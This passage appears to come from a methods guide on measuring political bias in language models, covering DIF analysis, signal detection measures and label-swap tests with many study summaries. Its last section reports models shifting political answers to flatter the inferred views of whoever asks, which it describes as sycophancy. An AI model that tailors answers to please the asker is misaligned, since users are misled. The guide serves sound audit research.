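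Dhar and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. The analyst ranks the items from smallest p-value to largest and compares each p-value with a limit, which is 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. For 100 tests, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value and 0.005 for the tenth smallest. The analyst then flags the last item that meets its limit and every item before it. In the maths test, 48.3% of the 187 problems were flagged, or about 90 per language. If the test's assumptions hold, no more than four or five of these should be false on average, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the result.

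Stewart and colleagues set a stricter standard, aiming for a 5% chance of even one false flag in each set of tests. Standard formulas can be unreliable with so few models, so they used simulation to set their cutoffs. They fitted an item response model to the real answers, then used it to generate 5,000 artificial datasets in which the developer made no difference. For each dataset, they recorded the largest DIF statistic for any item. They flagged a real item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of these maximums.

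Political testers could do the same with the number of models they have. But the simulated answers are only as realistic as the assumptions used to generate them. If the real models share training data and the simulation doesn't account for it, chance differences will be larger than in the simulation, and the cutoffs will be too low.

### Reviewing flagged items

Reviewers then have to work out why an item was flagged, which is often difficult. Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict DIF from the text of school test questions and looked for the words that influenced its predictions. The text explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on which groups they compared. Many of the words reflected minor topics that the test was supposed to cover, so removing them would have made the test worse. An item about tariffs might likewise be flagged on a political quiz because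 one group of models is better at economics.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for explanations of DIF between model families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma on five standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. They paired 250 items that had high DIF with similar items that didn't. Two language models labelled the content of each item without being told which items had high DIF. None of the ten yes-or-no features they checked, such as whether an item involved space or time, reliably distinguished the high-DIF items. The labelling models may have missed subtler causes, because nobody had checked their labels against those of human experts.

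Researchers also disagree about what to do with flagged items. According to *Examination of Gender-Related Differential Item Functioning Through Poly-BW Indices*, a review of 27 studies found that 30% removed them and 26% ignored them. On a political quiz, removal can erase the evidence of a difference in lean. If two groups of models differ only on items where the correct answer is unfavorable to one side, deleting those items would make the groups look equally neutral. The tester should leave flagged items out of the matching score but still report them.

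Reviewers should check the answer key, the translation and whether the item requires knowledge that the rest of the quiz doesn't. Ideally, they would do this before learning which group the item favours, since they may otherwise look harder for faults in items that embarrass their own side.

### A lean that every model shares

Even a perfect DIF analysis would miss a lean that all the models had in common. To see why, let the log-odds that model m answers item j correctly be:

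log-odds = θ_m − b_j + δ_m s_j

Here θ_m is the model's knowledge and b_j is the item's difficulty. The side s_j is +1 if the correct answer helps side A and −1 if it helps side B. The lean δ_m is positive if the model favours A. A positive lean makes the model more likely to get an item right when the correct answer helps A and less likely when it helps B.

Now subtract the same number c from every model's lean, and subtract c s_j from every item's difficulty:

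θ_m − (b_j − c s_j) + (δ_m − c) s_j = θ_m − b_j + δ_m s_j

The two new terms cancel, so every prediction is unchanged. A lean towards A that all the models share can therefore be described equally well as a difference in item difficulty, with items whose answers help A being easy and items whose answers help B being hard. Chen, Li and colleagues describe the same indeterminacy for ability and DIF, with ability in the place of lean.

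Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each have knowledge of 1 and all the items have a difficulty of 0. Model 1 leans towards A by 0.9 and model 2 by 0.5. They would answer correctly at these rates:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer helps A | 87% | 82% |
| Correct answer helps B | 52% | 62% |

Another set of numbers gives exactly the same table. Model 1 could lean towards A by 0.2 and model 2 towards B by 0.2, while the items have a difficulty of −0.7 when the correct answer helps A and 0.7 when it helps B. Both models lean towards A in the first account, but here they lean equally far in opposite directions, and items whose correct answers help B are harder. The data establish only that model 1 leans 0.4 further towards A than model 2 does.

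Testing a thousand more models wouldn't help, because each would add its own lean without determining the difficulty of the items. Researchers often resolve this with a convention. Zheng and Yang, for example, require the effects of the model families to add up to zero on each item, which counts anything the families share as part of the item's easiness. That is reasonable for comparing families, but it would hide a political lean that they all share. The shared part could be large, because models have learned from much of the same text. If their factual errors are as alike as their answers to Barmettler's Swiss political questionnaire, a DIF analysis would miss most of their lean.

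To measure the shared lean, a tester needs to know something about difficulty that doesn't come from the models' answers. One possibility is to write mirror-image items, which are equally difficult but help opposite sides. Swapping the party names in a prompt is a way to make them. For each pair, the model's knowledge and the item's difficulty cancel out:

log-odds (helps A) − log-odds (helps B) = 2δ_m

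In the example, model 1's log-odds are 1.9 on A's items and 0.1 on B's. If the items are equally difficult, the lean is half the difference, or 0.9, as in the first account. If B's items are harder by 1.4, as in the second account, the tester must subtract 1.4 from the difference before halving it, which gives a lean of 0.2. Any error in assuming equal difficulty therefore produces an error half as large in the estimated lean.

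The tester could instead estimate each item's difficulty without using the model's answers, for example by giving the quiz to a panel with equal numbers of supporters of each party. If the two groups were equally partisan, their leans would roughly cancel. But items that are hard for people may be easy for models. Most people don't know last year's trade deficit, while a model may have read it hundreds of times. The panel would be more useful for judging whether two items are equally difficult than for measuring exactly how difficult either one is.

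### Repeated samples and related models

DIF analysis needs many respondents, so researchers may be tempted to sample the same model repeatedly. For their 2025 study of American political ideology, Wachter and colleagues collected 105 responses from each of six models to each of 105 political statements. The resulting 630 responses per statement satisfied a rule of thumb that a study should have at least five times as many respondents as items.

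Two of the models were ordinary versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers also trained a liberal and a conservative version of each. The models answered in their own words, and a separate model classified each response as one of four levels of agreement or as a refusal to take a position. One equation estimated each model's tendency to refuse, and another estimated its lean from the remaining answers.

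It helps to measure refusal separately from political lean, because a questionnaire that forces a model to choose can make reluctance look like a political position. The ordinary ChatGPT avoided taking a position in 92.55% of its responses and the ordinary Llama in 55.02%, compared with 0.42% to 12.56% for the four trained versions. When the ordinary models did answer, their scores fell between those of the liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that such models are less biased than earlier studies suggested.

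The high refusal rates support that conclusion better than the lean scores do. The scale is relative to the trained versions, so a model can score between them and still lean well to one side. ChatGPT's score is also based on only the roughly 7% of responses in which it took a position, and the statements it answered may not be typical. Refusals can be partisan too if a model declines to discuss one side's statements more often than the other's, so the tester should compare refusal rates by side before treating refusal as neutral.

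The 630 responses are not equivalent to 630 respondents. Asking ChatGPT the same question 105 times shows how much its answers vary by chance, but says little about how another model would answer. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with a simple formula:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of responses, n is the number from each model, and ρ is the correlation between responses from the same model. If each model always gave the same answer, ρ would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 630/105, or 6. Even if ρ were 0.5, the 630 responses would be equivalent to about 12 independent ones, which is far too few to estimate the properties of 105 items for models in general. The study can still describe the six models it tested.

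Different models can cause the same problem if they are closely related. Suppose each group of 120 models in the worked example consisted of 20 modified versions of each of six base models, and that answers from versions of the same base model correlated at 0.5 after matching on ability. Each group would then provide only about as much information as 11 independent models. The standard error of the MH D-DIF would rise from 0.70 to about 2.3, and the item would drop from class C to class A because its value of −2.35 would no longer differ significantly from zero. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that models from one developer share training methods, which may have inflated the number of differences they found between OpenAI and Anthropic.

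Zheng and Yang took more precautions. Their data covered thousands of models, many of them modified versions of the same few originals. They used no more than five models per family from any one owner and divided the owners into two halves, so that no owner's models appeared in both. They checked whether the fifth of items with the highest DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other. Depending on the benchmark, 31.5% to 38.5% were, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The differences between families were therefore real, but many of the flagged items did not show high DIF again in new models.

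Such differences can matter when scores are close. Zheng and Yang rescored the models using only the half of the items with the least DIF, while keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same. On four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other switched order. When the same number of items was chosen at random, typically only 11% to 25% of those pairs switched. The two methods gave similar results on the remaining benchmark, and no family gained consistently across all five. A political ranking that separates two models by less than a point could be as sensitive to the choice of items, so a tester should rescore the models without the flagged items before saying which one leans less.

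## Separating the ability to tell true from false from the readiness to believe one side

Even with a sound answer key and fair items, a tester may not know why a model rejects more of one side's claims. The model might be worse at telling which of those claims are true, or it might have a higher threshold for accepting them. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of its use, such as deciding whether a faint tone is present in noise or whether a mammogram shows cancer. Political claims pose a similar problem, because true and false ones can look alike.

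### Discernment and threshold

Suppose a model labels each claim true or false. A *hit* is a true claim that it accepts, and a *false alarm* is a false claim that it accepts. The hit rate H is the share of true claims accepted, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false claims accepted. Two formulas turn these rates into *discernment*, d', and a *threshold*, c:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

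The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

The theory assumes that each claim appears to the judge to have some level of support. True claims and false claims each form a bell curve along this scale, with the true ones higher on average, and d' is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The judge accepts any claim above the threshold. The value of c is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the peaks, positive when the judge is sceptical, and negative when the judge is lenient. The formulas also assume that the two curves are equally wide. A tester who asks for probabilities instead of verdicts can check this by recalculating d' at several cut-offs. If the widths are equal, d' should stay about the same.

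A tester needs both true and false claims for each side, because false claims alone can't distinguish a model that tells true from false well from one that rejects nearly everything. Suppose two models each accept 10% of the false claims that help the left. If the first also accepts 90% of the true claims that help the left, its d' is 2.56 and its c is 0. If the second accepts only 10% of those true claims, its d' is 0 and its c is 1.28.

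He and colleagues built four such sets for their study of chatbot fact-checks. They collected 200 headlines, half of them false, and asked a politically mixed sample of people to rate which side each favoured. After dropping 43 that favoured neither side, they drew 33 at random from each set. All the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, while 62% of the true ones came from Reuters and the Associated Press, so a model could score well partly by recognising the style of a news agency.

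### Equal accuracy with unequal thresholds

In this invented example, a model judges equal numbers of true and false claims for each side:

| | Claims that help the left | Claims that help the right |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (H) | 90% | 70% |
| False claims accepted (F) | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Discernment (d') | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.38 | +0.38 |

With 100 claims in each of the four sets, this model would accept 30 false claims that help the left and reject 30 true claims that help the right. It would make only 20 errors that help the right, so three-quarters of its errors would help the left. If an audit reported only accuracy, the model would still look even-handed.

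The gap between the two thresholds is 0.76, but a small test would measure it imprecisely. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.24 to 1.28 with 33 claims in each set, as in He and colleagues' headlines, and from about 0.46 to 1.06 with 100 in each set.

Easy claims cause a different problem, because a model that accepts every true claim or rejects every false one has a rate of 1 or 0, and the z-score of either is infinite. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) used a standard correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims in the set. With 20 claims, the rates become 0.025 and 0.975. If a model that had rejected all 20 false claims accepted one instead, its c would fall by 0.16. A threshold gap between two nearly perfect scores may therefore be due to only one or two claims,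 so strong models need to be tested on hard claims.

The formulas also don't account for a model that declines to answer. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims it checked without outside information. If a tester counts these answers as rejections, c rises, and a threshold gap appears if the model abstains more often on one side's claims. If the tester drops them, the remaining claims may be unusually easy. The tester should calculate d' and c both ways and compare abstention rates by side.

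When a model gives a rating instead of a verdict, the tester chooses the cut-off for counting a claim as true. For example, GPT-5.4's results on PolitiFact claims imply a d' of about 1.7 and a c of about +0.5, but the researchers chose the cut-off, so this c reveals little about the model's own scepticism. The difference in c between two sides is still informative if the tester uses the same cut-off for both.

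### When unequal thresholds make sense

A threshold gap can arise without any preference for a side. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that outside the test 70% of claims that help the left are true, compared with 40% of claims that help the right. A judge who knew this and wanted to minimize errors would more readily accept claims that help the left.

The best threshold is the level of apparent support at which a claim is equally likely to be true or false. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, a study of animals, describes it as the point where the two bell curves cross once each has been scaled by how often its category occurs and how often a correct choice earns a reward. Here the rewards are equal. At a distance c above the midpoint between the peaks, true claims are e^(d'c) times as common as false ones would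 be if the two kinds occurred equally often. The threshold therefore has to satisfy:

share true × e^(d'c) = share false

Taking logarithms gives:

c = ln(share false / share true) / d'

With a d' of 1.81, the best threshold is ln(0.3/0.7)/1.81 = −0.47 for the left's claims and ln(0.6/0.4)/1.81 = +0.22 for the right's. These thresholds differ by 0.69, so the difference in base rates could explain nearly all of the 0.76 gap in the earlier example.

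Using the base rates improves accuracy only slightly, by 2.4 percentage points on the left's claims and 0.6 points on the right's, compared with setting c to 0 for both sides. But a judge who uses them rejects 25% of true claims that help the right and only 8.5% of true claims that help the left. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the judge may treat a speaker's group as evidence.

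The true base rates are also hard to find. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* cites an estimate that over 90% of articles from "fake news" sites before the 2016 US presidential election were pro-Trump. This suggests that false news can be very lopsided, but it doesn't give the share of each side's claims that are false, which the formula requires. Fact-checkers' archives don't give that share either, because they are selective.

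A tester can still test the base-rate explanation in two ways. The first is to tell the model that exactly half of the claims in each set are true, which makes the best c 0 for both sides. If the gap persists, the model is either ignoring the information or favouring a side. The second is to supply good evidence with each claim, which should raise d'. The formula implies that doubling d' halves the gap that base rates justify, so a gap that stayed the same size would need another explanation. Even a smaller gap wouldn't rule out partisanship, since a partisan model might behave as if one side's claims were true more often than they are.

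The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Lynn and colleagues give an equation for a threshold's expected value that includes this and the benefit of each kind of correct answer. If half the claims are true, a c of +0.38 with a d' of 1.81 is best when accepting a false claim is about twice as bad as rejecting a true one. The model in the example judges the right's claims as if this were so, and the left's as if the reverse were. A developer might have good reason to require more support for some subjects, such as medicine, where false claims can injure people. If one side makes more medical claims, the average threshold for its claims will be higher. The tester should therefore compare the two sides within each subject.

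### How partisanship affects people's judgements

Psychologists have used these measures to study how people judge political claims. Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, asked 1,353 Argentines to classify 30 statements by politicians as true or false. The fact-checking organisation Chequeado had found 15 of them true and 15 false. A separate group rated how well each statement fitted the views of voters for the main centre-left and centre-right coalitions. These ratings were used to score how closely each statement matched each participant's politics. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted its hypotheses and methods before the researchers collected the data.

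When a statement matched a participant's politics more closely by one standard deviation, the participant's readiness to believe it rose by 0.66, whether it was true or false. That shift would raise a 50% chance of accepting a false statement to about 75%. Participants' ability to tell true statements from false ones rose by only 0.08, in an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance.

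Perez Santangelo and Solovey measured the threshold from the false statements alone, as −z(F), so their figure differs a little from the c defined above. Because discernment also rose, c as defined above would fall by about 0.70. They also point out that accuracy can get worse even as discernment improves. When half the claims are true, a judge with a d' of 1.81 and a c of 0 is right about 82% of the time, but one with a d' of 2.0 and a c of −0.7 is right only 79% of the time.

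Each statement appeared with the politician's name, position and photograph, so participants may have been reacting more to the politician than to the claim. The study can't separate the two.

Hubeny and colleagues showed plain-text headlines instead. In their first study, 141 Democrats and 133 Republicans judged 80 headlines, 20 in each combination of true or false and pro-Democrat or pro-Republican. The participants were sceptical, accepting 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones. Their thresholds for accepting a headline averaged 0.66 lower when it suited their own party. This matches the Argentine figure only by coincidence, since that figure is the effect of one standard deviation and this one is the gap between two sets of headlines.

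Suppose a participant has the average d' of 0.52 for both kinds of headline, and thresholds 0.66 apart, centered on the overall average of 0.38. This person would accept about 38% of false headlines that suited their party, but only about 33% of true headlines that suited the other party.

The effect also appears in *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people from 31 American studies. A closer match between a headline and a person's politics raised readiness to believe it by 0.29 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.37). The estimated effect on discernment was 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20), so there may have been none. In people, then, partisanship seems mainly to shift the threshold for believing a headline, and a test that reports only overall accuracy could easily miss that shift.

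It's less clear why the threshold moves. Hubeny and colleagues discuss two explanations. People might accept congenial claims because doing so feels good, or they might be using their prior beliefs about the world, as a judge relying on base rates would. The researchers tested for traits that would support either explanation, such as neuroticism for the first and overconfidence for the second, but found no robust associations with the size of the gap. Sultan and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that congenial headlines are more familiar. In the six studies that measured familiarity, it had a strong effect on belief (1.03) and no clear effect on discernment. A language model could likewise accept one side's claims more readily because they appeared more often in its training data.

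*Spotting false news and doubting true news*, another meta-analysis, found that people were more sceptical of headlines shown with an image or as social media posts than of headlines in plain text. If a test of models took one side's claims from social media and the other's from newspapers, a similar effect in the models could be mistaken for partisanship.

### False assumptions about German parties

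In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested whether models correct false assumptions in questions about German politics. They took parties' positions on 38 policies from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting-advice tool, and wrote questions that assumed the opposite. For example, one asked whether voters had noticed that the conservative CDU/CSU was against Ukraine joining the EU, when it was in favour.

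GPT-4o corrected 60.5% of the false assumptions about the far-right AfD, 39.9% of those about the left-wing Die Linke, and about 26% of those about the centre-left SPD and the CDU/CSU. Lachenmaier and colleagues call this a notable political bias, but add that the model may be imitating people's tendency to challenge controversial topics.

These rates can't separate discernment from the threshold, because all the assumptions were false. If we count every answer that didn't correct the assumption as accepting it, the false-alarm rates are 39.5% for the AfD and 74% for the SPD. The hit rates are missing, and different hit rates would lead to opposite conclusions:

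| Invented hit rates | d' for AfD | d' for SPD | c for AfD | c for SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD 77%, SPD 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| AfD 98%, SPD 87% | 2.3 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

In the first row, the model tells true statements from false ones equally well for both parties but is more likely to reject statements about the AfD. In the second, it is equally likely to reject statements about either party but is much better at telling true from false when they concern the AfD. Lachenmaier and colleagues also collected answers to questions with true assumptions but did not analyse them, so the missing hit rates could probably be calculated from existing data.

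The researchers checked what the models knew by asking directly whether each party held each position. GPT-4o was right on 89.5% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 63.6% of those whose correct answer was "no". Counting evasive answers as errors, this gives a d' of about 1.6 and a c of about −0.45, so the model was fairly knowledgeable but inclined to agree. These figures combine all the parties, and a separate d' and c for each party would be more useful.

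Knowledge seems to explain part of the gap. The researchers asked each direct question three times in each form. When GPT-4o answered all six correctly, it then corrected the false assumption every time in 57% of cases for the AfD and 46% to 52% for the other parties. When it answered only two or three correctly, the figures were 25% for the AfD and 0% to 8% for the others. The second result suggests that GPT-4o was also readier to challenge statements about the AfD when it had little relevant knowledge. But two or three correct answers out of six is a crude measure of knowledge, and some AfD positions may be easy to guess from the party's reputation.

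Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, found signs that plausibility affects how often a model rejects false assumptions. Their questions falsely assumed that a politician had done something at another party's conference. GPT-4o rejected 94% of the assumptions when the activity was unlikely, such as karaoke, but 74% when it was ordinary, such as a speech. It rejected 91% when the two parties were Die Linke and the AfD, and 70% when they were Die Linke and the SPD. A Die Linke politician is much less likely to speak at an AfD conference than at an SPD one, so a judge who used base rates would show the same pattern. These assumptions were all false too, so this study can't separate d' from c either.

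Even complete data might not show which party the model favours, because correcting a false statement about the AfD's policy helps the AfD only if the real policy is more popular than the misstated one.

### Flattering falsehoods about national leaders

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) first asked four models to rate world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). China's DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral did, and higher still in simplified Chinese. But it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi. Mistral, which is French, didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did. The ratings therefore show some home favouritism in DeepSeek, but not that models generally favour their own country's leader.

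The researchers then tested whether a favourable view of a leader makes a model believe falsehoods about that leader. They instructed DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold one of the five levels of favourability, then asked how much they agreed with two false stories about each of six leaders, one flattering and one hostile. In one story, Vladimir Putin had knelt before Xi in Moscow. Agreement with the flattering stories rose strongly with the assigned favourability. Agreement with the hostile stories usually fell, but much less in GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's answers to the hostile stories about Xi and Macron barely changed.

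This experiment can't separate d' from c because it included no true stories. A model told to admire Xi might accept more flattering claims whether true or false, which would be a lower threshold (c), or it might become worse at telling true claims from false ones (a lower d'). The experiment also doesn't measure home bias directly, because the researchers told the models what attitude to take. It shows that these models' agreement with falsehoods can shift to match an assigned attitude, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek agrees with more falsehoods about China when it hasn't been assigned one.

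A further weakness is that there was only one story of each type per leader, so the 500 samples at each level of favourability measure how consistently a model responds to that story, not how it treats flattering claims in general. Some stories also included value judgements, and agreeing with a value judgement isn't a false alarm. One story called Volodymyr Zelenskyy the "hero of our time", and another called Joe Biden the most competent president at international relations.

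A better test would use many true and false claims about each country, with flattering and hostile claims in both groups, and wouldn't tell the models what attitude to take. If DeepSeek had a lower threshold than American models for accepting claims that flatter China, a higher one for claims that embarrass it, and told true from false about equally well for both kinds, that would be much better evidence of home bias. The tester would still have to rule out the possibility that the models had learned different things from their training data about how often such claims are true.

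## Changing the speaker or the asker while keeping the claim the same

A model may give two parties' claims different verdicts because the claims themselves differ. A swap test rules out that explanation by showing the model the same claim twice and changing only a label, such as the party of the person who posted it. The evidence for the claim stays the same, so a consistent change in the verdict must come from the label. This makes swapping the most direct check for viewpoint skew. Models often see such labels in practice. For example, DeVerna and colleagues instructed an AI fact-checker to expect the source of each claim.

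### How to run a swap test

The tester writes matched prompts that differ only in the political label given to the speaker or asker, and records how likely the model is to call the claim false for each prompt. The tester then subtracts one probability from the other for each claim and averages the differences across claims. The subtraction removes anything that affects both versions equally, such as how hard the claim is to check.

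Suppose a model calls claims false 40% of the time when the poster supports party A and 43% of the time when the same poster supports party B. This gap might not be political, because models also react to irrelevant details. A tester can check this by changing one of these instead, such as the poster's favourite colour. If changing blue to green also moves the verdicts by 3 percentage points, the party gap is no larger than the effect of an irrelevant detail.

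A gap of zero needs checking too, since the poster's profile may not affect the model's answers at all. The usual safeguard is a positive control, a change that ought to affect the answer. For instance, the tester could add that fact-checkers had rated two of the poster's earlier posts false. If the answer stays the same, the zero gap between party labels is little evidence that the model is impartial.

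### Posters with different jobs

In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) used all of these steps to test whether models doubt people with lower-status jobs. They attached claims that PolitiFact had rated to invented social media profiles. In their cleanest comparison, four versions of a profile differed only in the job. Two jobs were lower-status, such as line cook, and two were higher-status, such as accountant. They gave all four versions the same level of education, which was plausible for every job.

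They measured p, the probability that the model answers "False" as a share of its combined probability for "True" and "False". The quantity they estimated was the *job gap*:

job gap = z(p with a lower-status job) − z(p with a higher-status job)

Here z is the same function as in the formula for discernment. A positive gap means that the model's answers are more skeptical of the lower-status poster. When p is near 50%, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 percentage points in p.

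AlDahoul and Zaki mainly wanted to know how the gap changes during post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. They compared six families of models before and after this stage, using 1,792 claims. They counted a family only if its models answered in the right format, distinguished true claims from false ones reasonably well, and passed a positive control based on the poster's record. Google's Gemma 3 27B failed the control in one of the two profile formats, so they excluded it.

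They also measured how much post-training changed the models' reactions to favourite colours, star signs, seasons and pets. They added this *drift* to the ordinary margin of error:

95% interval = change in job gap ± 1.96 × √(standard error² + drift²)

Only two of the models showed a rise in job-based doubt that exceeded drift. The gap rose by 0.021 in Tülu-3 70B (interval 0.007 to 0.036) and by 0.023 in OLMo-2 32B (0.002 to 0.044). Both were post-trained with versions of Tülu-3, an openly published recipe. Meta's post-training of the same base model used for Tülu-3 70B changed the gap by only −0.002, so the rise seems to come from the recipe rather than the base model. Alibaba's and Mistral's post-training had no clear effect either.

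The effect is tiny, and in OLMo-2 it appeared when the profile was a natural line of biography but not when it was a list of attributes. In a further test of OLMo-2 on 400 new claims, the gap was −0.009 before post-training and +0.014 afterwards, so the model went from slightly favouring lower-status posters to slightly disfavouring them. Its true-or-false verdicts differed between jobs in only about 2% of pairs. These differences favoured lower-status posters by a net 0.9 percentage points in the base model but were balanced in the finished one. Someone deciding whether to use the finished model would care about its final gap rather than how much the gap had changed. That final gap was about half a percentage point in probability and undetectable in the model's verdicts.

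AlDahoul and Zaki then tested seven commercial models, sending each 36,000 requests based on 800 claims. None rated claims as more likely to be false when they came from lower-status posters. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated those claims slightly less likely to be false, by 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o appeared to lean the same way, but their gaps were not statistically significant after a correction for testing seven models. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no detectable gap.

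In the positive control, telling the models about the poster's two earlier false posts raised the ratings by 1.3 to 7.0 points, so the models were using the profiles. But the one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed with the poster's record. For these three models, an audit that collected only verdicts couldn't have distinguished equal treatment from a measure too insensitive to show a difference.

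### The party labels

In a smaller test in the same study, AlDahoul and Zaki compared posters described as "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or neither on 552 politically neutral claims. Post-training shifted Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B towards doubting Republicans more than Democrats, by 0.021 and 0.064 respectively, and shifted OLMo-2 32B the other way by 0.024. The direction therefore varied with the base model, whereas the job effect varied with the post-training recipe.

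The shift in Tülu-3 70B is about 2.5 percentage points near the middle of the scale, three times the model's job effect. But AlDahoul and Zaki treat the party results as secondary and give no confidence intervals for them. Three model families also judged posts by Democrats false less often than posts with no party label. That could be a preference for Democrats, or the models may be less likely to judge a post false when the poster discloses something personal. Comparing Democrats with Republicans avoids this problem, since both disclose a party.

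Using only neutral claims also avoids mistaking a model's response to a speaker's motive for partisanship. If a Republican and a Democrat both praise a Republican tax cut, only the Republican has an obvious motive. But the restriction leaves out the claims on which partisanship would probably matter most. The tests of commercial models didn't vary party, so their reassuring results about jobs can't be extended to party.

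### Errors that looked like findings

Several apparent effects disappeared during the project. One came from a seemingly reasonable correction for the fact that post-training makes models better at telling true from false. AlDahoul and Zaki multiplied the base model's gap by this improvement, about 2.5, before subtracting it from the final gap. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this produced an apparent rise in job-based doubt of 0.069, while the plain change was only 0.011. These figures imply a gap of roughly −0.039 before post-training and −0.028 after it, so the model was lenient towards lower-status posters both times, and the apparent doubt came from the multiplication. They therefore recommend reporting the plain change first.

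Post-training changed reactions to an emoji showing the poster's favourite colour by up to 0.029, more than the job effect in either Tülu-3-trained model. Without that comparison, such drift could also have made almost any profile detail look like the source of a small bias.

Of the 11 model families and sizes tested, five failed a validity check. Some could hardly tell true claims from false ones, others didn't react properly to the poster's record, and one almost never answered with the required words. The failures weren't obvious, because all five still produced numbers that someone could have reported as bias.

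### Changing who asks

A tester can also keep the question the same and change the person asking it. Törnberg and Schimmel did this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), collecting 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the Political Compass and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center. For the larger Pew set, they checked whether each model's answer was closer to those of Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning Americans.

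All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires when they had no information about the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 Pew questions that most divided the parties and added an opening sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question".

| Stated asker | Share of answers closer to Democrats, range across six models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
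| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and moved every model to the Republican side of the midline. An introduction from a university researcher studying AI changed the share by no more than 5 points, so the models weren't reacting to introductions in general. On the Political Compass, the conservative introduction also moved five of the six models from left to right of centre.

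Most of these questions ask for opinions, so the changed answers aren't necessarily errors, but they show that a single score can't describe how a model will answer everyone. The introduction may have worked partly as an instruction, because "As a conservative Republican" can sound like a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly contributed, but argue that it can't fully explain the changed answers.

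### Is the eightfold difference a ceiling effect?

The models' answers shifted 8.0 times as much for a conservative asker as for a progressive one (0.081 against 0.010), measured by how close they were to the answers of each party's supporters. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants left-leaning answers, so identifying the asker as a progressive changes little. A simpler explanation is that the answers were already so far left that they had little room to move further.

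The shares in the table fit the simpler explanation well. With the middle of each range as a rough average, the models were closer to Democrats on 73.5% of questions by default, so they could move at most 26.5 points to the left and 73.5 to the right. The progressive introduction moved them 15.5 points left and the conservative one 45 points right, about three-fifths of the possible movement in each case. By this measure, the models responded about equally to both askers.

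The distance measure exaggerates the difference because a single answer can't exactly match a divided party. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans answer "yes" to a question. A model that answers "yes" is at a distance of 0.4 from the Democrats, and no single answer is closer. A progressive introduction can't reduce that distance, but a conservative one that changes the answer to "no" reduces the distance from the Republicans from 0.8 to 0.2. The exact ratio between the shifts is also unstable. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the shift towards Democrats for a progressive asker was about zero, while the shift away from them for a conservative asker barely changed.

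They also found that models further to the left by default moved further right when the asker was conservative (correlation 0.80) and less far left when the asker was progressive (−0.79). They interpret this as a sign that models accommodate their audience. But, as they acknowledge, a ceiling effect predicts the same pattern, because a model that starts further left has more room to move right and less room to move left. Each shift is also calculated using the default score, which can create a correlation by itself. With only six models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.98.

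A follow-up with the 30 most divisive questions provides better evidence that the models treat an unidentified asker as left-leaning. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time for an unidentified asker, 87% for a progressive and 19% for a conservative. Still, a model might name the answer it would give anyway, and its report may not reflect what determines its answers.

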